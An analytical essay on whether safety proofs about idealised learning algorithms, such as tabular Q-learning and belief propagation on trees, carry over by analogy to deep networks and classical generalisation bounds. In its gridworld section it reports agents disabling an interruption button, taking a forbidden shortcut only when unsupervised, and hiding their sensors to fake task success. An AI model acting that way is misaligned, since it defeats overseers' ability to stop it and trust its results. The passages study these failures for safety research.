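# Deep learning by analogy: can idealised models justify heuristic learning algorithms?

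## The argument from an algorithm with a proof to one without

Deep learning, the family of methods behind most present-day AI systems, adjusts the parameters of a neural network, often billions of numbers, until the network does well at some task. The algorithms that make these adjustments work, but for most of them nobody has a theorem that covers the conditions in which people use them. Many have simpler relatives about which mathematicians have proved a good deal. In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents, suggested that AI safety might use this similarity. Her example was deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to choose actions and is analogous to simple Q-learning, an older algorithm that does the same job with a table and has a mathematical theory. In the same way, Kosoy said, people might one day have a toy algorithm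 with rigorous arguments that it is aligned (that it pursues the goals its makers intend), and a messier algorithm, about which they can prove nothing directly, that is arguably analogous to the toy.

An *idealised algorithm* is simple enough that its behaviour can be proved from stated assumptions. People use a *heuristic algorithm* because it works or seems plausible, though no theorem covers the conditions in which they use it. The *transfer* is the step from "the idealised algorithm has this property" to "the heuristic algorithm has it too", and most of the difficulty is in this step.

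### Three routes from theory to safe AI

Kosoy told Petillo that theory could help in three ways, the last of which is analogy. One is to develop a theory of deep learning, or at least some strong conjectures about it, which researchers could combine with a theory of agents to prove things about the kind of system that companies already build. Another is to abandon deep learning and construct new AI algorithms that people understand from the start. If neither works out, she said, "we could at least reason by analogy".

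Work on a theory of deep learning has advanced since she spoke. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that one is emerging, though they still call present understanding "primitive" and say that practitioners find their training methods largely by trial and error. The theory they foresee would mostly give average-case predictions, which hold for typical inputs. A safety argument will often need a worst-case statement, which holds for every input, including those an adversary picks. Kosoy gives deep learning theory a low priority in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), partly because universities already work on it and partly because a breakthrough might speed up AI capabilities. Her own group studies how a learner can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding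 proposal, she says this work may explain why deep learning generalises or lead to competitive new algorithms with strong guarantees. If it succeeds, it could serve either of the first two routes.

Analogy is attractive because it needs the least mathematics, only a proof of one result about one toy model. But it loses part of the benefit of a proof. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that proving a design is aligned does not bring certainty, but reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. She thinks this is much better than relying on a series of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. Moving from a toy model to a real system by analogy is such a step. I think this is the right reason to call analogy a fallback, and it would apply even if the proof about the toy model were flawless.

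### Learning, and theorems about learning

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). It takes an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, passes it through a chain of simple linear and nonlinear transformations, and returns an output. The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable parameters together. The *loss* L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does on a collection of examples, the *training data*. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeating one small correction:

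θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L, the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Researchers then measure the loss on *test data*, which they kept out of training, to check whether the network has learned something general or only memorised its examples. Training and test data usually come from the same source. *Distribution shift* occurs when the system in use receives data from a different source.

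In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards rather than from examples of right answers. It observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward* and observes the new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. The *value* of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows the policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Simple Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values, one for each pair of state and action, and under suitable assumptions the estimates converge to the correct values. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network.

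A *guarantee* for a learning algorithm is a theorem that the algorithm has a certain property if the listed assumptions hold. For *convex* losses, which are bowl-shaped so that every local minimum is a global one, gradient descent is guaranteed to converge to the global minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex, but gradient descent tends to find good parameters anyway. Kosoy told Petillo that researchers have some insight into why but not the full answer. She also pointed to theorems showing that, for arbitrary data, the learning problem can be intractable for every algorithm, even when some setting of the network's parameters would fit the data perfectly. Deep learning must therefore owe its success to some property of real-world data, and nobody has a mathematical description of that property. This makes it hard to argue by analogy, because we can't compare the idealised algorithm's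 assumptions with a corresponding list for the heuristic algorithm until someone finds that description.

The usual guarantee in reinforcement learning is a regret bound. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses by having to learn, compared with having made the best fixed choice from the start, and the bound caps this loss for every environment in some class. Whether a useful bound exists depends on the class. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a state with a good reward and action B leads permanently to a state with a bad one. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can only guess, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess, so no algorithm has a useful regret bound that covers both. Theorists commonly assume that environments have no such traps, but the real world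 does have them, such as cliffs an agent could fall from.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument from analogy needs four premises:

1. The idealised algorithm has property P under assumptions A.
2. The heuristic algorithm is analogous to the idealised algorithm.
3. P survives the differences between them.
4. P is the property that safety needs.

If all four hold, the heuristic algorithm is safe in the respect that matters. The argument can fail at any one of them, and a small example about off-switches from the research literature shows how.

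Suppose a warehouse robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it will learn to stay indoors. A different robot might learn to disable its shutdown button. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns, so that it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that simple Q-learning has this property, provided that interruptions work by temporarily overriding the agent's actions. Because Q-learning scores an action by the best that could follow it, regardless of what the agent did next, a forced action does not lower its estimates. Their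 assumptions include a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, then tested whether deep agents behave in the same way. Their environments are grids of at most ten cells by ten. In one, the way to the goal runs through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the episode ends. The agent can take a detour to press a button that switches the interruptions off. Pressing the button earns more reward, but the designers wanted the agent to leave it alone. After a million steps of training, Rainbow, an extended form of deep Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theorem about tabular Q-learning would suggest. The argument from analogy appears to work in this case, with a network of two hidden layers in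 place of the table.

The argument would have failed at premise 1 if Rainbow had been based on Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that scores an action by what the agent actually did next. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa is not safely interruptible unless it is modified, so even if a deep network imitated the unmodified version perfectly, there would be no property to carry over. In the case Kosoy cares about, where P is alignment, premise 1 is so far only a hope. Kosoy and her collaborators list results such as regret bounds for simple decision problems, and in *AI alignment metastrategy* she says that the theory has a long way to go before it can support an alignment method with high confidence.

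A2C, the other agent in the same experiment, is a case where premise 2 fails. It learns from the consequences of its own behaviour, including interruptions, and it learned to press the button. Someone could call it analogous to Q-learning because it is also a deep reinforcement learner and Leike and colleagues gave it the same grid, reward and network size, but those similarities have nothing to do with interruptibility.

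Premise 3 nearly failed for Rainbow itself. When an interruption replaced the agent's proposed move left with a move up, the program had to record "up" rather than "left". Leike and colleagues report that their result depended on this and required a small change to their code. A textbook comparison of Q-learning and deep Q-learning would not include this detail. Premise 3 also has to cover differences in circumstances. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false for a robot that can fall down a stairwell. The theorem is still true, because it covers only environments that meet this assumption, but its conclusion can't be transferred to that robot.

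The argument also depends on whether interruptibility was the right property to want. The same kind of Rainbow agent that left the off-switch alone did badly in other environments in the suite. In one, a forbidden shortcut cost 30 points only if a supervisor was present, and the agent took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. In another, the reward counted tomatoes that looked watered, and the agent put a bucket over its head, which made every tomato look watered. If someone had argued that the agent was safe in general because it was interruptible, these would be failures of premise 4.

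One of the grids is more troubling, because the feature that secures P does harm there. The agent can collect a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks, it then moves at random most of the time. Q-learning values drinking the whisky by the best outcome that could follow, which is a straight walk to the gold, so Rainbow drank it. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow the update rule from Sarsa, which is not safely interruptible, it learned to walk around the flask.

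Real systems face the same hazards in messier forms. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several ways a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely. A shift in the input distribution or a worst-case prompt from an adversary threatens premise 3. A misspecified reward threatens premise 4, since a proof that an agent will maximise its reward does not show that the agent is safe when the reward is wrong. Even a small distribution shift can cause failure. In another grid, Leike and colleagues moved a bridge over lava by one cell between training and test. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5 in the altered grid, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

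### Suggesting a design and justifying trust

Kosoy suggested to Petillo that analogy with algorithms that have a theory might justify trust in an AI system. She cited as precedent that researchers design many deep learning algorithms by such analogies. This precedent is good evidence that analogies suggest things worth trying, but much weaker evidence that they can justify trust.

A designer who borrows an idea from Q-learning can build and run the new algorithm without believing that the theorem carries over. If it fails, the designer loses some computing time and usually adjusts the algorithm until it works. Leike and colleagues, for example, needed "quite a bit of hyperparameter tuning" to get their agents to maximise even the visible reward on a ten-by-ten grid. Those adjustments did not come from the theorem, so the finished algorithm's success only partly supports the analogy. People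 also remember the borrowed designs that worked and drop the others, so one cannot tell from the remembered designs how often a proved property carries over.

Using an analogy to design an algorithm has a further advantage over using it to justify one, because the designer can measure reward and loss. For safety, Leike and colleagues had to write a second scoring function for each grid, hidden from the agent. They point out that in real applications this function exists only implicitly, in what the designer wants, where neither the agent nor the designer can read it directly. An analogy used as justification has to support the claim that an algorithm has a property in situations where nobody has measured it.

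The off-switch experiment falls somewhere between the two uses. The theorem predicted what Rainbow would do and indicated which move the program should record, and a test confirmed the prediction. Most of our confidence in that agent should come from the test. An AI system whose failure would be a catastrophe cannot be fully tested, which is why Kosoy does not want to rely on experiment alone. The plan she favours in *AI alignment metastrategy* still includes experiments, but theory comes first. The first tests are chosen to carry minimal risk if the theory contains errors or its assumptions fail in practice, and later tests are gradually more ambitious. An argument from analogy could be part of this sequence, but it would have to justify trusting the system in use wherever that system goes beyond the largest test anyone was willing to run.

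## What makes one learning algorithm analogous to another

Premise 2 of the argument from analogy is that the heuristic algorithm is analogous to the idealised one. People use "analogous" for anything from a proved inequality to a borrowed idea, and how much one can transfer from the idealised algorithm to the heuristic one depends on which they mean. Most cases involve one of five links, from strongest to weakest: a bounded approximation, a limit, a borrowed rule, matched behaviour and a shared motivation.

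### Five links

In a *bounded approximation*, a theorem bounds the difference between the two algorithms' outputs, under conditions that the real system meets. Any property of the idealised algorithm that an error of that size can't change then also holds for the heuristic one. Suppose an exact calculation gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease, and the bound is one percentage point. The heuristic answer must lie between 29% and 31%, so it will correctly show that the disease is less likely than not. But it might wrongly rank this disease as more likely than a second one whose exact chance is 30.5%.

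A *limit* is a simpler system that the real one approaches as some quantity grows. For example, neural networks approach an infinitely wide network as they get wider. One can infer that a large enough system will behave almost like the ideal, but knowing how large requires a proof of how fast the gap closes. Some properties don't carry over at all. A staircase from one corner of a unit square to the opposite corner gets closer to the diagonal as its steps get smaller, but its length is always 2, while the diagonal's is about 1.41. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a condition from the philosopher Ronald Laymon that rules out such cases: as a system's properties get closer to the ideal, its behaviour must too.

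An algorithm has a *borrowed rule* if it performs the same update as the idealised algorithm in conditions that break the theorem's assumptions. Deep Q-learning, for example, borrows its rule from tabular Q-learning. The theorem then implies nothing about the heuristic algorithm, but its proof shows how each assumption is used, and so where the heuristic algorithm might fail. The theorem can also suggest hypotheses to test, such as that Rainbow would be indifferent to its off-switch.

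Two algorithms have *matched behaviour* if measurements of them agree but nobody has derived one from the other. For example, the loss curves of large models resemble bounds proved for convex problems. Such a match supports predictions of the same quantity under similar conditions. It gives little support to claims about unmeasured properties, because the agreement may have different causes in the two cases.

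With a *shared motivation*, the designer took only an idea from the idealised algorithm. One may infer that the new algorithm is worth trying. Such an analogy can guide research for years and still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms emit light much as tuning forks emit sound, so they searched atomic spectra for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way.

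This ranking is rough, because a limit with no known convergence rate can be a worse guide to a particular network than measurements of that network. The link between two algorithms can also be stronger for one property than for another, so a claim that they are analogous is incomplete unless it names the property.

### Which similarities count

Philosophers of science have long asked when a similarity supports a conclusion. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse wrote analogies out in two columns. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) repeats her simplest example, which is about whether there are humans on the Moon. Earth and the Moon are both spherical, which is part of the *positive analogy*, the known similarities. Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none, which is part of the *negative analogy*, the known differences. Humans are part of the *neutral analogy*,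 the features of Earth that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out on the Moon. When someone argues by analogy that a heuristic algorithm is safe, safety is part of the neutral analogy.

Counting the entries in each column does not work. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical form as "is congruent with" between line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour often gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse therefore also required that the similarities include observable ones, that the known features be causally connected to the inferred one, and that no essential feature of the source be known to be missing from the target. The argument for humans on the Moon fails the last requirement, because humans need air and the Moon has none.

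Analogies in mathematics can't rely on causal connections, so Paul Bartha's 2010 account replaces these with two conditions that also cover proofs. *Prior association* requires a clear, explicit connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. *Potential for generalisation* requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference between source and target. In his example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so by analogy the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

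We can assess this conjecture by looking at the proof for rectangles, which needs only the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. A box with sides a, b and c has faces of area ab, bc and ca. These areas have a fixed sum, and their product is (abc)², the square of the volume. Three numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the critical step has a counterpart for boxes and the conjecture is true.

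To apply Bartha's method to learning algorithms, we take the proof of property P, list everything the proof uses, and check which items the heuristic algorithm lacks. If it lacks none, as far as anyone knows, then it is plausible that the heuristic algorithm also has P, which for Bartha means only that the hypothesis merits investigation. He denies that an analogy can raise the probability of a hypothesis, because people already knew about the similarities when they assigned that probability. Hesse thought that some analogies could raise it. This disagreement matters more for safety than for design, because showing that a hypothesis merits investigation does not justify deploying an algorithm.

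### What a toy model can explain

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) argues that what a toy model can explain depends on whether it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. A model in which the Earth orbits the Sun with no other planets is false, but Newtonian mechanics shows how to add the other planets and correct the orbit. The model can therefore explain why the Earth's actual orbit is roughly an ellipse.

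Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation has no such theory behind it. Agents of two colours live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the colours separate. The model shows how segregation could arise among people without strongly racist attitudes, but not that Chicago became segregated this way, since it leaves out income and education, and we have no general law for working out how they would change the result.

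Idealised learning algorithms are mostly in the same position as Schelling's model, because deep learning has no confirmed general theory we could use to work out what happens when we put the omitted parts back. A proof that a toy agent is aligned would explain how alignment is possible, but premise 3 of the argument requires more than that.

### Belief propagation, with and without loops

Belief propagation is a good test of these definitions because people use the same update rule in cases with and without a theorem to cover it. It computes probabilities in a network of uncertain quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, where a line joins two quantities if one directly affects the other. For example, a doctor who has observed some symptoms may want the probability of each disease. The doctor could find this by summing over every combination of the unobserved quantities, but each yes-or-no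 quantity doubles the number of combinations.

Judea Pearl's algorithm, from the 1980s, avoids this by passing messages between neighbouring nodes. In a simplified notation, the message from node i to node j is

mᵢⱼ(y) ∝ Σₓ eᵢ(x) cᵢⱼ(x, y) ∏ₖ mₖᵢ(x)

Here x and y are possible values of nodes i and j, eᵢ(x) measures how well x fits the evidence at node i itself, and cᵢⱼ(x, y) measures how compatible the two values are. The product runs over every neighbour k of node i except j. The final belief at a node is its own evidence multiplied by all its incoming messages, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

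Leaving out j stops j's own evidence from coming straight back to it. This is enough on a tree, a graph without loops, because cutting any line splits the tree in two. Messages from different neighbours therefore rest on separate evidence, and it is correct to multiply them. On a graph with loops, evidence can travel round a loop and be counted again as if it were new. For example, if a disease starts at even odds and a symptom favours it by 3 to 1, its probability should be 75%. Counting the symptom twice makes the odds 9 to 1, or 90%.

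Running the algorithm on a graph with loops therefore uses a borrowed rule and breaks an assumption critical to the proof. Pearl warned, in a passage quoted in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 1999), that messages "may circulate indefinitely around the loops", and that even if they settled, the resulting probabilities would be wrong. He nevertheless recommended the method as an approximation.

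It was an extremely good approximation in error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. Turbo codes, which Berrou and colleagues introduced in 1993, encode the same data with two fairly weak codes, one of which receives the data in shuffled order. Each code has a simple decoder, and the two decoders take turns, each passing on what it has inferred about a bit beyond what the other supplied. Turbo codes came close to the Shannon limit, the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible.

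McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, showed that turbo decoding is belief propagation on a graph with loops. Pearl's theorem could not explain why it worked, and researchers already knew of cases in which it failed to converge. McEliece and colleagues suspected that more general theorems remained to be discovered.

Murphy and colleagues asked whether codes were a special case. They ran belief propagation on four other networks with many loops and compared the results with exact probabilities. The first was an artificial layered network of a type common in image analysis, and the second was a small artificial medical network with random links between diseases and symptoms. The third, ALARM, came from medical experts and was meant for monitoring patients in intensive care. On these three the algorithm always converged,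 after an average of about 10, 9 and 15 rounds respectively, and its answers were close to the exact ones. On the fourth, a medical network called QMR-DT with about 600 diseases and 4,000 possible findings, it converged in none of the four patient cases they tried. Nearly every probability alternated between two quite different values.

QMR-DT has the same kind of layout as the small medical network, but its diseases typically have prior probabilities of around 1 in 1,000, while the small network's priors were drawn at random between 0 and 1. When Murphy and colleagues lowered the priors in the small network, it began to oscillate too. When they gave QMR-DT random priors, all four cases converged to accurate answers. They guessed that atypical evidence caused the oscillation, since many positive findings are very unusual when diseases are rare. But the layered network still converged when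 they gave it atypical evidence.

These results are awkward for any method that starts from the proof. The algorithm fails on QMR-DT with real priors but succeeds with random priors, even though both versions have the same graph and update rule and break the same assumption. Pearl's theorem holds for every choice of priors, so nobody who went through its assumptions would have thought to check the priors.

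Murphy and colleagues also tried to stop the oscillations. Averaging the two values gave poor answers. Blending each message with the previous one often made the algorithm converge, but in several cases to quite inaccurate probabilities. In their experiments the unmodified algorithm had been accurate whenever it converged, so they suggested convergence as a quick check on whether the method suits a problem. That check was no longer reliable once they changed the algorithm to make it converge.

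### Theorems that came later

Some of the missing theorems have since been proved. *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology* (Weiss and Freeman, 1999) proved that when the variables are jointly Gaussian, the algorithm finds the exact means if it converges, whatever the pattern of loops. Guarantees for general graphs still require strong assumptions of this sort, according to *Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* (2026).

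*Belief Propagation and Tensor Network Expansions for Many-Body Quantum Systems* (Midha, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a borrowed rule, belief propagation, in quantum physics. Physicists describe states of many particles with tensor networks, which are graphs of linked arrays of numbers, and use belief propagation to calculate with them. The exact result is the belief propagation result plus corrections from loops in the graph. If the correction from a loop with ℓ edges is at most about e^(−cℓ), where c is greater than a threshold c₀ that depends on the graph, then the error in the free energy per node, a standard summary of the whole system, is at most e^(−(c−c₀)). The threshold is needed because long loops can far outnumber short ones, so the corrections have to shrink faster than the number of loops grows.

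Midha and colleagues proved that if the same condition holds, correlations between distant particles fall off exponentially. At a critical point, where a material changes from one phase to another, these correlations fall off more slowly, so the condition cannot hold and the method must fail. In simulations of a standard model of magnetism, the corrected method was accurate far from the critical point and failed near it. The guarantee also depends on starting the expansion from a good set of messages, which ordinary message passing may not find.

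Pearl's argument for trees does not use the series expansions that this proof needed. Bartha gives a similar example from calculus, where a theorem about inverting functions of one variable also holds for many variables, but the easy proof does not extend and mathematicians needed new ideas. Even when an idealised algorithm is a special case of the heuristic one, as a tree is of a graph, its proof may not help in the general case.

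### Judging an analogy before the outcome is known

The same history is the best argument that nobody can tell in advance whether two algorithms are analogous. Experts had Pearl's proof and knew exactly which assumption failed, but they could not have predicted from it that belief propagation would work for turbo codes and not for QMR-DT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule" for valid inference by analogy. If people call two algorithms analogous only after the heuristic one has succeeded, the analogy adds no evidence beyond that success.

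However, an analogy can be informative in advance if we expect less from it. Bartha's method requires only the proof and a description of the target. Pearl reasoned in much this way, and both problems he warned about occurred on QMR-DT. The messages oscillated, and when Murphy and colleagues forced them to settle, some of the probabilities were wrong. We can also take measurements that need little computation and don't require knowing the right answer, such as checking whether messages are settling or estimating how fast the loop corrections shrink.

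The second argument is right about the link, and the first is right about the outcome. We can establish beforehand which link holds, and for which property, because that depends on what people have already proved or measured. For a bounded approximation, we then also know the outcome to within the error bound. For a borrowed rule we don't, and we can trust a check such as convergence only after someone has tried it on cases with known answers. Murphy and colleagues could do this because they had exact probabilities to compare with. For alignment, the known answers come mostly from small artificial settings, such as the gridworlds with their hidden scoring functions.

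## Classical theories of generalisation and deep networks

When belief propagation failed on QMR-DT, researchers at least knew which theorem no longer applied. For deep networks, the obvious place to look for such a theorem is statistical learning theory, which studies when a learner that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Its best-known theorems apply to neural networks directly, without an analogy, but they guarantee almost nothing for networks of realistic size.

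### Capacity and the size of the training set

A classifier's *training error* is the fraction of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its *test error*, in this theory, is the fraction it would get wrong among new examples from the same source. The classical bound has the form

test error ≤ training error + a term of order √(capacity / n)

where n is the number of training examples. It holds with high probability for every classifier in a class at once, such as every setting of a network's parameters, so it doesn't matter how the training algorithm chose among them.

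The capacity of a class of functions measures how many patterns of labels it can produce. The standard measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. With two labels, it is the largest number d such that the class can label some set of d points in all 2^d possible ways. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. A line can split the corners of a triangle in any of the eight ways, but no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other, and every other set of four points has a similar obstacle. A class with a large capacity could have fitted almost any labels, so a good fit is weak evidence of a real pattern in the data.

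In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images in ten categories. One was a small version of the image classifier Inception with 1,649,402 parameters. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least about as large as its number of parameters. If we take 1.65 million as the capacity, the second term is √(1,650,000 / 50,000), or about 5.7. The test error is then bounded by 570%, which is true of any classifier. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. Reducing the term to ten percentage points would take 165 million images. The exact constants and the use of ten categories instead of two would change these figures, but the bound would still be vacuous.

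### Fitting random labels

Counting parameters might exaggerate a network's capacity, because training may only ever reach a small, simple part of what the network can represent. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each network twice with the same learning rate and other settings, once on the real data and once on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. The random labels have no connection with the images, so the copy contains no pattern to learn.

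Inception reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the real labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about the same as guessing. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

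The classical term depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples, which were the same in both runs. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must allow for a gap at least that large in both runs, even though the gap with the real labels was 14 points. Calculating the VC dimension more carefully can't avoid this. The same problem affects bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, and on uniform stability, which measures how sensitive a training algorithm is to replacing one example, whatever the labels are.

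*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we can't reply that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class of networks. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would have to be small for random labels too. Test error on random labels is always high, so training error would also have been high, but it was almost zero.

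Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, does not explain the result either. The 85.75% figure comes from a run with the explicit regularisers turned off. Adding random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised it only to 89.05%. AlexNet, another of the networks, was an exception to the general pattern because it failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned weight decay on.

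### Bounds for the network that training found

The experiment rules out bounds that treat every network in a class alike. An older family of theorems, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, treats them differently. Before seeing the data, one gives each possible network h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a simple relative of these bounds, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

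R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here R(h) is the expected error on new data, R̂(h) is the training error and Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 for an error rate. If a network takes L bits to describe in a code fixed in advance, one can give it the weight P(h) = 2^(−L), so ln(1/P(h)) becomes L ln 2. The bound then depends on the size of the compressed network instead of the capacity of the class.

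This bound can distinguish the two runs of the random-label experiment. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories must contain the roughly 166,000 bits of information in those labels. The second term is then at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. If someone could compress the network trained on real labels to 2,000 bits without changing its predictions, the term would be about 0.12.

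Compression to that degree is hard, but researchers have obtained useful bounds. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) lists a bound of 40.9% on ImageNet, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time.

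Language models need a different measure of error. They predict text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time, and their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case with 20 training tokens and 3 bits of storage per parameter. The training loss is about 2, and the bound adds at most about 1.8. The bound applies to a rounded version of the model that mixes a little random guessing into its predictions, and it covers only new next tokens in contexts the model saw in training, not whole new documents.

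Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, get shorter descriptions by recording how to train a network instead of its parameters. A student network generates candidate batches of training data, and a teacher network, which is learning from real data, selects one for the student to train on. Anyone who has the student's starting point and the random seed can rebuild the student from the list of selections. Each selection takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how much their predictions differ, so the list is short when the predictions are similar. For language models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the description took around one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds are the best so far for language models with billions of parameters, and they get tighter as the models grow. However, they apply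 to the student, not to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to reinforcement learning with a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained a teacher on problems with checkable answers, then transferred what it had learned to a student, which was the original model with a far more compressible update. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

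As guarantees of accuracy, these bounds add little to an ordinary test. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and a standard calculation shows with 95% confidence that Inception's true accuracy is at most about 1.2 points below its score on them. The bounds also stop holding when the distribution changes. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for a new distribution, but it requires labelled examples from that distribution. The compression term then disappears, leaving the same calculation as for an ordinary test.

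They are mainly valuable as explanations, because they identify a property, compressibility, that is enough for a network to generalise. They do not explain why training finds compressible networks. Finzi and colleagues, for example, infer from the training curve that a model contains little information, but acknowledge that they do not explain why the curve has that shape.

### The same behaviour in simpler models

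Simon and colleagues write that neural networks generalise better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain. Wilson thinks such claims exaggerate the mystery, because PAC-Bayes bounds are decades old and much simpler models behave the same way.

One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with powers up to x¹⁵⁰. Fitting it to a few points without restriction would usually give a wildly oscillating curve. Wilson adds a penalty, Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, that weighs more heavily on the coefficients of higher powers. If the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is nearly straight. If they are pure noise, the high powers let the curve pass through all of them. Like Inception, the polynomial can fit noise perfectly and still generalise when the data have a pattern.

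Another example is a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that predicts an output from the outputs of similar inputs. When some CIFAR-10 labels were altered, it still fitted every training label, and its test accuracy fell steadily as more labels were altered. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in neural networks. Linear models also show *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as one adds parameters.

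These examples make an analogy between deep networks and simpler models more plausible by removing an apparently critical difference. But they show only that the models behave similarly. Wilson used a penalty to bias the polynomial towards simple curves, whereas Inception had no such bias deliberately built in. Wilson suggests that, among the parameter settings that fit the data in larger networks, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly, so training is likely to reach one that generalises well. In support, Wilson cites Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew parameters at random until the loss was low and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. Wilson says it is still an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

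Wilson also accepts that some differences are real. The polynomial combines fixed powers of x, whereas a neural network learns which features of its input to use. This difference matters for any theory that keeps the features fixed, such as the neural tangent kernel for very wide networks.

### A preference for simple programs

Some researchers propose that training a neural network approximates an ideal form of inference. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a learner that considers every program as a possible source of its data. It gives a program of length L the weight 2^(−L), discards those that contradict the data, and predicts with the rest. No computer can run this procedure exactly, partly because no algorithm can determine in general which programs ever finish. These researchers hypothesise that deep learning does something similar with a feasible amount of computation, and that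 it works because real data come from processes with short descriptions.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) provide some direct evidence. They trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113. The network soon memorised the 30% of possible sums it was trained on, but did badly on the others. Much later in training, it got nearly all the others right. By then it was representing numbers as angles and adding the angles, a compact procedure that works for every sum. However, the training used weight decay, which builds in some preference for simplicity.

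The evidence from larger models is less direct. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that language models tend to generate sequences with short descriptions, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss.

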